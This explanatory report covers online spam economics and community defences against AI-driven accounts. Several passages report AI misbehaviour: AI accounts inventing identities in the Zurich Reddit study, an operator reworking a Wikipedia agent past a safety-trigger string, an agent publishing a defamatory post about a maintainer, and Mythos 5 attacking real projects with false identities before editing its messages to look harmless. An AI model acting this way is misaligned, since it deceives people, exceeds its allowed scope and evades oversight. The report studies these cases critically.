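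Spammers can pass an account-age test by waiting, and they can use a script to open topics and wait ten minutes. Votes are harder to get because other people have to like the post.

### Why newcomers pay

All these systems treat newcomers worse than established members. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explained why a site can hardly avoid this. If people can easily abandon an account with a bad reputation and open a new one, nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so a site that welcomes all newcomers will let cheats back in.

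The model is a game with many rounds. In each round, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each scores 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, each scores 0. After each round, a share α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but anyone can freely take a new name.

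If names were permanent, members could punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. When new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Members could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large group a single malicious member or accidental click would then end cooperation for everyone.

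The arrangement that survives is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate, and established members sometimes cheat them. A member gains one extra point by cheating, so the dues only have to be high enough to cancel that gain when the cheat starts again under a new name. The average score per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 if names were permanent. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better.

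In the model, if a tenth of the members are new in each round, the average is about 0.95. That is a small loss overall, but newcomers bear all of it. They average about −0.05 in their first round, while established members average 1.06.

Friedman and Resnick also described a real case, an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

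An entry fee for each name could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that each person could get only once, an early form of anonymous credential. The computer scientists Ford and Strauss similarly argue that bans fail because online identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous.

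### When abuse pays

For someone who already has an account, abuse that ends in a ban pays when

gain from the abuse > cost of a replacement account + future value of the old one.

An account's future value is high for a shop with ten years of good reviews and close to zero for a spammer who opened the account for a single campaign. The spammer therefore has to worry only about what it takes to replace the account, including building up a new record.

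Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an account costs $0.30 and a forum restricts it for 30 days. Keeping it active costs $0.02 a day, which pays for two posts at the price assumed earlier for an agent. A trusted account then costs

$0.30 + 30 × $0.02 = $0.90.

If a spam campaign earns $2 before the forum bans the account, the spammer makes $1.10 and can start again. The 30-day wait needn't slow the spammer down much either, because a spammer who opens one account every day will have a new one ready every day after the first month.

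Suppose instead that a person has to write the posts, spending five minutes a day at $3 an hour. Upkeep rises to $0.25 a day and the trusted account costs $7.80, so the same campaign loses $5.80. Even a seven-day probation would make it unprofitable. With the agent writing the posts, the forum would need an 85-day probation to reduce the profit to zero, and every honest newcomer would have to wait as long.

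### What accounts cost

Fake accounts have been on sale for years. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents.

Buyers wanted older accounts because sites suspend new accounts on weaker evidence than old ones. Yet age added little to the price. One seller's accounts were typically 323 days old and cost four cents each, the same as the market median. Twitter eventually caught only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. If a site rewards age alone, a seller therefore only has to wait for its accounts to qualify.

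Checks at registration made more difference. Many sites now text a code to a new member's phone, and sellers use banks of SIM cards to receive these codes for their customers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks the sellers' prices. The table combines the older prices with the index's averages for July 2024 to July 2025, which come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

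| For sale | Price each | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter account, email not confirmed | $0.03 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Twitter account, email confirmed | $0.05 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Facebook account, no phone check | $0.10 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Facebook account, phone check passed | $0.45–1.50 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Text-message check for X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | University of Cambridge |
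| Text-message check for Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | University of Cambridge |
| Text-message check, all platforms, United States | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| Text-message check, all platforms, Japan | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |

The Facebook prices come from advertisements that Thomas and colleagues did not test, so some may have been scams. The Cambridge figures cover only the text-message check, not an account with a month of good posts. The American average is close to the $0.30 in the example above. Japan's high price reflects expensive SIM cards and rules on photo identification, which a forum owner can't change. A forum could refuse phone numbers from countries where they are cheap, but it would also shut out honest people who live there.

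When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, their purchases worked 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another.

Sites can also make purchased accounts unreliable. Thomas and colleagues found patterns in the sellers' invented names and registration habits, and used them to identify several million accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered. The researchers bought more accounts immediately afterwards, and 90% of them no longer worked on delivery. Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices, but a buyer who gets one working account out of ten pays 40 cents for it instead of four, unless the seller replaces the rest.

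### The Zurich experiment

The best evidence that AI accounts can earn a good reputation comes from an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 without the members' consent. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

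The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.
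3. The models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content. One of the accounts then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes, so that it didn't appear suspiciously fast.

Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from the specially trained model 9% and human replies 3%. The gap between personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error, so the profiling may have had no effect.

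These percentages probably make the AI look somewhat too persuasive. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. People who abandon a discussion seldom award deltas, and the researchers did not report whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%, which is still well above 3%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

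The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma, an average of about 300 for each of the 34 accounts that the researchers later disclosed. That is probably enough to meet the karma requirements of many Reddit forums. The researchers used models that are now long out of date. However, a person approved each comment, so the experiment doesn't prove that an unsupervised agent could have kept the accounts going.

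The accounts earned much of this reputation with comments about invented lives. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. In 43% of them the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. Karma and deltas record whether readers liked a comment or found it convincing, but readers had no way to check whether the writer had lived through the experiences described.

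### Who noticed

According to the draft, members never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The moderators found out from the researchers in March 2025 and informed the members on 26 April.

Reddit's own systems did better, and Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts. A spokesperson said the company had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit doesn't seem to have explained how it identified them. Registration or connection data are a likelier explanation than the writing, since readers had seen nothing odd in it.

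At this rate of loss, a spammer would pay for 34 accounts for every 13 that survived. In the example above, this would raise the cost of a trusted account from $0.90 to between about $1.40 and $2.35, depending on how early the other accounts are lost. At the upper end, the $2 campaign would no longer be profitable.

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose profile said it was an AI that checked facts. YouTube removed many of its first comments. The researchers suspected that the cause was either the links in the comments or the admission that a bot had written them, so the case is only weak evidence that disclosure led to the removals. At least one user dismissed the account as ChatGPT. If declared agents get worse treatment than undeclared ones, a reputation system gives operators a reason to hide that their accounts are run by AI.

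### The objections

The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. Their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists some of the roles the AI had played, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

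The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving members. That method avoids deception, but it can't test whether real readers would notice the AI or reward it. The researchers' argument is therefore strongest for the finding about detection, but does little to justify inventing a rape victim or profiling people who had come for a debate.

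404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

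Some of the harm may outlast the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, honest newcomers will again suffer for it, as they did in the parents' support group.

### What a good record is worth

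Reputation works best on people who want to keep their accounts. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer whose order went wrong. The seller sent him a cheque for more than he had paid and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The same incentive can apply to AI agents. A member who lets an agent post from a ten-year-old account has good reason to supervise it, because he has a lot to lose if the agent misbehaves.

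A good record predicts good behaviour only while the owner still values the account. A spammer's agent can answer gardening questions for a month to build a reputation, then use the account to advertise a casino. Someone who steals a member's password can exploit that member's reputation without having to build one.

Instead of lengthening the probation, a site can limit what an account can gain. It might hold the first link that any account posts, regardless of the account's age, or review an account that suddenly changes its subject. If these checks cut a spammer's takings per account from $2 to $0.50, a spammer who sacrifices an account that costs $0.90 loses money. Honest newcomers wait no longer than before, but established members lose some of the freedom they had earned.

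Votes are open to manipulation too. XRumer already used one account to answer another, and five accounts that upvote a sixth account's answer can earn it the 50 points it needs to comment on Stack Overflow. Outside help is also cheap. The University of Cambridge cites an earlier study in which 200 fake comments cost about ten dollars. A site can ignore votes within a closed circle of accounts. This would stop a crude ring, but not agents like those in Zurich, whose votes came from real readers.

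The economists Di Lizia and Shevchenko note that banned users can easily open new accounts, which makes it hard to measure how much bans deter people. Requiring users to earn points before they can edit can also turn newcomers away without leaving any record. Someone who wants to correct a single error in an old answer has no reason to spend weeks earning points first, so they leave and the correction is lost. Holding the correction for approval would keep it, if somebody has time to read the queue.

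## Human moderators and approved bots

Most automatic defences pass their doubtful cases to a person. A filter holds a comment it can't classify, a browser check flags an odd visit, and a forum holds a newcomer's first post. These cases all go into a moderation queue, and how well the queue works depends on how fast the moderators can read.

### How a queue fills up

Suppose that λ posts a day enter a queue and the moderators can review μ posts a day. If λ is greater than μ, the backlog after *t* days is

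(λ − μ) × *t*.

A forum that holds 120 posts a day for review but reviews only 100 will have a backlog of 600 posts after 30 days. At that rate of review, the backlog shrinks only if the forum holds fewer than 100 new posts a day.

Waits become long even before that point, and a few extra posts a day can lengthen them sharply when moderators are already near capacity. If posts arrive at random and some take longer to judge than others, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days, by a standard formula. For moderators who can review 100 posts a day, this is 72 minutes when 80 posts arrive, nearly five hours when 95 arrive and a whole day when 99 arrive.

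AI agents strain the queue because they make posts much cheaper to write but no faster to review. In the earlier example of a person keeping a spam account active, each post took two and a half minutes and cost 12.5 cents, while an agent's post cost one cent. If a moderator needs 30 seconds to judge a post and their time is worth $15 an hour, each review costs 12.5 cents, which is the same as the human spammer's post but more than ten times the cost of the agent's. Reviews may even take longer now, since anyone can dismiss a casino advertisement at a glance but a plausible answer needs checking.

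### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and it reduces the reading by judging a program once instead of judging every edit it makes. Wikipedia's bot policy requires automated editing to be harmless and useful, to have approval, to use a separate account and to have a responsible operator. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group handle the requests:

1. The operator files a public request that describes the task and how fast the bot will edit.
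2. If the task looks useful, the group allows a short trial, often of about 50 edits, and editors inspect the results.
3. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task only. A different task needs a new request.
4. The account receives a bot label, which lets editors hide its work from their lists of recent changes.

An approved bot should make no more than about one edit every ten seconds, or every five if the task is urgent. The slower rate still allows 8,640 edits a day, but if someone notices a fault after an hour, there are only 360 edits to undo. Any administrator can block a faulty bot, and many bots have a page where ordinary editors can switch them off.

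The bot's page must name its operator, but a Wikipedia username is enough because the operator has a reputation on the site to lose and has to answer questions there.

One of the best-known approved bots, ClueBot NG, has removed vandalism since 2010. Its neural network, trained on edits that people had classified, scores each new edit between 0 and 1. The developers choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept among constructive edits and set the cut-off score to meet it.

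They first accepted a rate of 0.25%, when the bot caught about 55% of vandalism, and later lowered it to 0.1%, when it caught about 40%. The table applies both rates to an invented batch of 10,000 edits, 700 of them vandalism.

| False-positive rate | Vandalism removed | Vandalism left for people | Constructive edits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 385 | 315 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 280 | 420 | 9 |

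The stricter setting protects 14 honest editors from wrongful reverts but leaves 105 more bad edits for people to find. This is a reasonable trade-off on a site with many volunteers, because they can undo vandalism later, while a newcomer whose first edit is removed may never return. ClueBot NG also normally reverts the same editor on the same page only once a day, so someone it has misjudged can restore the edit.

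### An agent without approval

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the text as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then declared on its user page that it was an AI agent. It used Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person directing each step.

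One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account and later asked on its talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still write, what the account had been for. The agent replied at length and gave a full name for its operator.

When an editor tried the string again, it had no effect. The editor searched the project's public code history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Meanwhile, the agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and lost access to the talk page as well.

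Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the 'I'm being censored' playbook* reports that, according to the agent's blog, the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. An accountable operator would have filed a bot request before the first edit, and the approvals group would have learned that the agent would be writing whole articles, which Wikipedia already prohibited. Such an operator would also have switched the agent off after the block, so no editor would have needed to improvise a way to stop it.

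The case also exposed a weakness in the rules. Some editors argued that the existing ban on "bot-like editing" covered AI agents, but others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. TomWikiAssist edited at that pace, so a speed limit would not have revealed it.

A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, never declared itself, so editors had even less evidence to work with. On 19 March they reported that it was making AI-written edits through residential proxies and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. An approval procedure can't help with an undeclared agent until someone reads its edits and becomes suspicious.

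Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI text during the same period. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for deletion without the usual discussion. In March 2026, they adopted a guideline against using language models to write text for new or existing articles. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the vote was 40 to 2. The earlier guideline had prohibited only using them to write new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own.

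These rules reduce how much reviewers have to read, because they can remove a fluent article on evidence that a model wrote it, without first finding a false claim. Accurate AI text is removed too, and honest writers whose prose looks artificial are at more risk of having their work removed. The March guideline covers text rather than accounts, so an agent that only repaired broken links would fall under the older bot policy.

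Operators don't always accept that such policies apply to them. Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, requires bots to have permission before they join a channel. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents built with OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes, against the rules. Several operators had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't cover their software. The staff discussed making the policy more explicit.

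### Labels on Reddit

Reddit announced a looser scheme in March 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an "App" label, and developers register their programs so that Reddit can contact them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Registration doesn't seem to involve a trial or a judgement about whether the bot is useful. Reddit encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and personal posts, whereas Wikipedia requires it.

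Reddit still removes an average of 100,000 spam bot accounts a day. If an account only looks automated, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if no proof is given. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, described these checks as rare and ruled out sitewide identity checks. Most members should therefore never notice the scheme, unlike a CAPTCHA that every visitor has to solve.

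A volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine chores but writes every comment by hand might still receive the App label. Users also worried that people Reddit wrongly suspected would have to hand over biometric data to get their accounts back. Reddit plans to use members' accusations as one of its signals, so a hostile group could trigger a check by reporting someone with unpopular opinions. Huffman's announcement included no specific protection against this.

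The checks also can't show who writes the posts, because a person can prove that they are human and then let an agent use the account. Reddit partly accepts this, since it has no sitewide rule against AI-written text and lets each community set its own rules.

### Judging humanity on AskHistorians

AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, is one of the stricter communities. Sarah Gilbert, one of its moderators and a researcher of online communities, explains its approach in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Reddit's voting favours early replies, so the moderators remove jokes, links and brief comments to leave room for thorough answers, which take longer to write. They also remove AI-generated answers, because a model can post one long before a historian finishes writing.

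The moderators used to assess only expertise, but now they also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. They sometimes get this wrong and ban real people. Members make the same mistake about one another. Gilbert writes that those whom members accuse are seldom bots and often experts, in one case a famous historian. Accusations fall disproportionately on people with disabilities and people who learned English as a second language, and some of the accused leave.

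Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5% of Reddit's content is AI-generated. If the same were true of answers on AskHistorians, a moderator who mistook 5% of human answers for AI would wrongly suspect almost as many answers as were AI-generated.

AskHistorians removes public accusations, allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Appeals are the best protection for someone a moderator has misjudged, but they give moderators more to read, and an agent can write an appeal as easily as a post. TomWikiAssist's complaint was a small example of this. computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) describes a forum moderator who removed a post that seemed AI-written, after which a group of new accounts appeared in support of its author. A forum can limit this by accepting only one appeal per decision, from the affected account.

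### Reports to curl

Open-source software projects also have queues, because they invite strangers to report faults and propose changes. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, have documented theirs unusually well. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that three or four security reports arrived each week and that seven maintainers shared the work of assessing them. Each report took between a few hours and several days to assess, and usually involved more than one maintainer.

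In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. When Stenberg ended the scheme, he explained that the maintainers had confirmed over 15% of reports in earlier years but less than 5% in 2025. Many of the false reports were written by AI and described faults that didn't exist.

The maintainers had tried milder measures first. LWN reports that they added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. A few people admitted that they had, but then reporters stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

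At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg hoped this would remove the reason to invent them. He decided against charging reporters a fee because it would deter people with genuine findings, and handling international payments and refunds would make more work.

Junk reports declined, though curl's move from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time might have contributed. It returned to HackerOne in March without the payments. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem, even though nearly every report now involved AI. The effect of ending the bounty is hard to separate from that of better AI models, which were becoming good at finding real bugs.

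But the reports kept coming, and by late May more than one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025. Each was long and detailed. Stenberg said he spent almost all day working through them and worried about his colleagues' health. People advised him to ignore anything written by AI, but he replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were usually accurate and that leaving real flaws unfixed would endanger curl's users.

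The maintainers then limited the queue by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). For a time in October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. If each report took six hours of work and each of the seven maintainers could spare two hours a day, they would finish just over two reports a day and the backlog would grow by nearly eight a day.

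In the same month, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not they used AI. It also began to handle minor vulnerabilities in public so outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. However, public handling also lets attackers read about a minor flaw before a fix is ready.

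An accountable operator would have tested each suspected flaw before reporting it, checked whether someone else had already found it, and attached a repair. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source code, comes close to this. The curl project asked to join, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic rated 44 low in severity and one medium. Each came with material to reproduce the fault, and many had suggested repairs.

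Material like this should make each report quicker to check, and curl's maintainers know whom to ask if they want fewer reports at a time. But they still have to read the reports, and at six hours each, 45 reports would occupy the seven maintainers for about 19 days.

### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun turned on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and the agent had offered a small speed improvement to it on GitHub. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors.

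According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that it had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy. The agent remained active on GitHub and nobody claimed responsibility for it, so Shambaugh had no operator to complain to.

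The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised. Outsiders can't easily check this account. If it is true, the agent acted independently, but that doesn't excuse the operator, who had given it a way to publish without review.

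An accountable operator would have noticed that the task was reserved for people and kept the agent away from it. He would have read anything the agent wrote about a named person before it was published. He would also have put his contact details on the agent's profile, so that Shambaugh could ask him to take the post down and stop the agent. These steps would not have required a better model, but they would have taken some of the time the operator saved by leaving the agent unsupervised.

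### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally caused a more serious incident. It was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI identified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

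In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This was a Sybil attack on a human reviewer. It failed, but AISI concluded that in several cases success was close, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

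In October, AISI (2026) investigated why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

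AISI was a far more accountable operator than the others. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the attack, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and published an account of its mistakes. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, and AISI had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone.

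AISI has since decided to restrict internet access by default, monitor agents during tests, and design each exercise assuming that a model may go beyond its task. If these controls had been in place in July, they might have stopped the malicious code before it reached the maintainer's queue.

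## Cutting off spammers' income, hosting and tools

A moderator can reject a spam comment, but the spammer can post another on the next site. But spammers depend on outside services such as search engines, web hosts and banks. When one of these cuts them off, spam can decrease across thousands of sites at once, however well the messages are written.

### Nofollow

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (January 2005) announced a way to deny spammers the search ranking they wanted. Blogging software would add the attribute `rel="nofollow"` to every link visitors posted, and Google would ignore those links when it ranked pages. Readers could still see and click the links. Google stressed that the attribute would not count against the blog where the comment appeared.

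Yahoo and MSN Search supported the label too. The makers of WordPress, Blogger and other programs agreed to add it automatically, so most bloggers didn't have to do anything. Rosenberg (2005), in *Blows against the spampire*, wrote that comment spammers "ought to go away" once blogging tools did this by default. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was also optimistic but reported Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in case they reached an undefended site.

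Pilgrim was right, and the profit condition helps explain why. Suppose a template post costs 0.01 cents and one in fifty earns the five cents of the earlier example, for an average return of 0.1 cents per post. If nine in ten sites used nofollow, the average return would fall to 0.01 cents and the spammer would only break even. If fewer did, spamming every site would still be profitable.

Some site owners had good reasons not to label every link. distler (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, labelled the web addresses that commenters gave for themselves but not the links inside their comments, out of respect for their contributions. Wikipedia's editors discussed using the label selectively, according to The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005).

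Nofollow also didn't stop spammers from profiting when readers clicked their links. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that in 2019 Google closed comments on its own blog for webmasters, where most had been off-topic or spam. Nobody knows how much more spam there would have been without nofollow.

### From the message to the bank

Other spammers want sales rather than a higher search ranking, and a sale needs a bank to process the payment. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this business from the spam message to the payment. It studied email spam but noted that blog spam uses the same business model. The spammer usually only advertises, and earns a commission of 30% to 50% from a sales programme that runs the shop.

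The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010.
2. They visited the advertised sites and recorded who had registered and hosted them. The domains they visited accounted for 98% of the addresses.
3. They grouped similar pages and identified 45 programmes or shop brands selling medicines, copies of luxury goods or pirated software.
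4. They bought goods from the main programmes, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer's records showed which bank received the money.

One email in the study came from a network of hijacked computers and advertised Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the order arrived from India ten days later.

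The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and the 76 that were authorised led to only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam for each programme. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

The researchers couldn't buy from all 69,002 domains, so they calculated these percentages by assuming that every site in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. The study left out pornography and gambling.

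Domain registration was concentrated too, with almost 40% of the domains at one Russian registrar, but the banks are harder to replace.

| What the spammer loses | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From $30 a month for a host that resists complaints |
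| Merchant account (for taking card payments) | The few banks that knowingly accept high-risk sellers | Set-up fees and a wait of days or weeks |

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve spammers. Test purchases could update a list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. In four months of further purchases, only one new bank appeared.

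The researchers expected political difficulties. Selling these goods may be legal where the banks are, and spammers argued that Western countries were merely protecting their own markets. But American card issuers had already refused some online gambling payments, so the idea had a precedent.

### When banks close accounts

From 2011, Visa tightened its rules, and companies whose products were being copied began to complain about individual merchant accounts. A company would make a test purchase, find out which bank had received the money and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the process required neither a judge nor a police officer.

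*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next bought from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
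| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

The last row hardly differs between the two groups, so complaints mostly drove sellers to another bank rather than out of business. Moving was expensive, though, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and the seller can lose this money when the account closes. At sales of $1 million a month, six months of withheld revenue comes to $600,000.

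Campaigns against sellers' accounts worked best when they were persistent. One large software company pursued every new account that sellers of pirated software opened, and within weeks a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all programmes selling pirated software had closed. Medicine sellers faced less complete campaigns and mostly survived.

The survivors found several ways round the complaints. Two programmes that sold software stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts. Others disguised the nature of their sales, and one took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. Some medicine sellers asked new customers for identity documents to screen out test buyers. This also deterred real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

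McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that, by 2016, payment processors serving such sellers shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Even so, McCoy made more than 300 purchases of counterfeit goods, and 97% of them led to three large Chinese banks (WUSF, 2016). The business therefore still depended on very few banks, though not the same ones as before.

Pressure on payment processors can work against comment spam that leads to a card sale. AkiraBot advertised a search-ranking service for about $30 a month, according to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam*, so a single test purchase might have identified its merchant account. Such pressure can't stop the threats that AO3's authors receive, because the people sending them aren't selling anything.

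### McColo and port 25

Cutting off a host can work faster than closing an account, but the effect may not last. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the computers that controlled six large networks of hijacked PCs. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, after an investigation by the *Washington Post*, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The hijacked PCs kept running but no longer received instructions.

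Reported falls in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted only the spam that got past its lists. Cloudmark, a filtering company, argued that the shutdown had hit minor spammers and spared the largest, according to The Register (2008).

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and confirmed a large drop in spam. The simplest checks also became less useful. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day that were sent to addresses that didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards. This fits Cloudmark's claim that the cruder spammers had suffered most.

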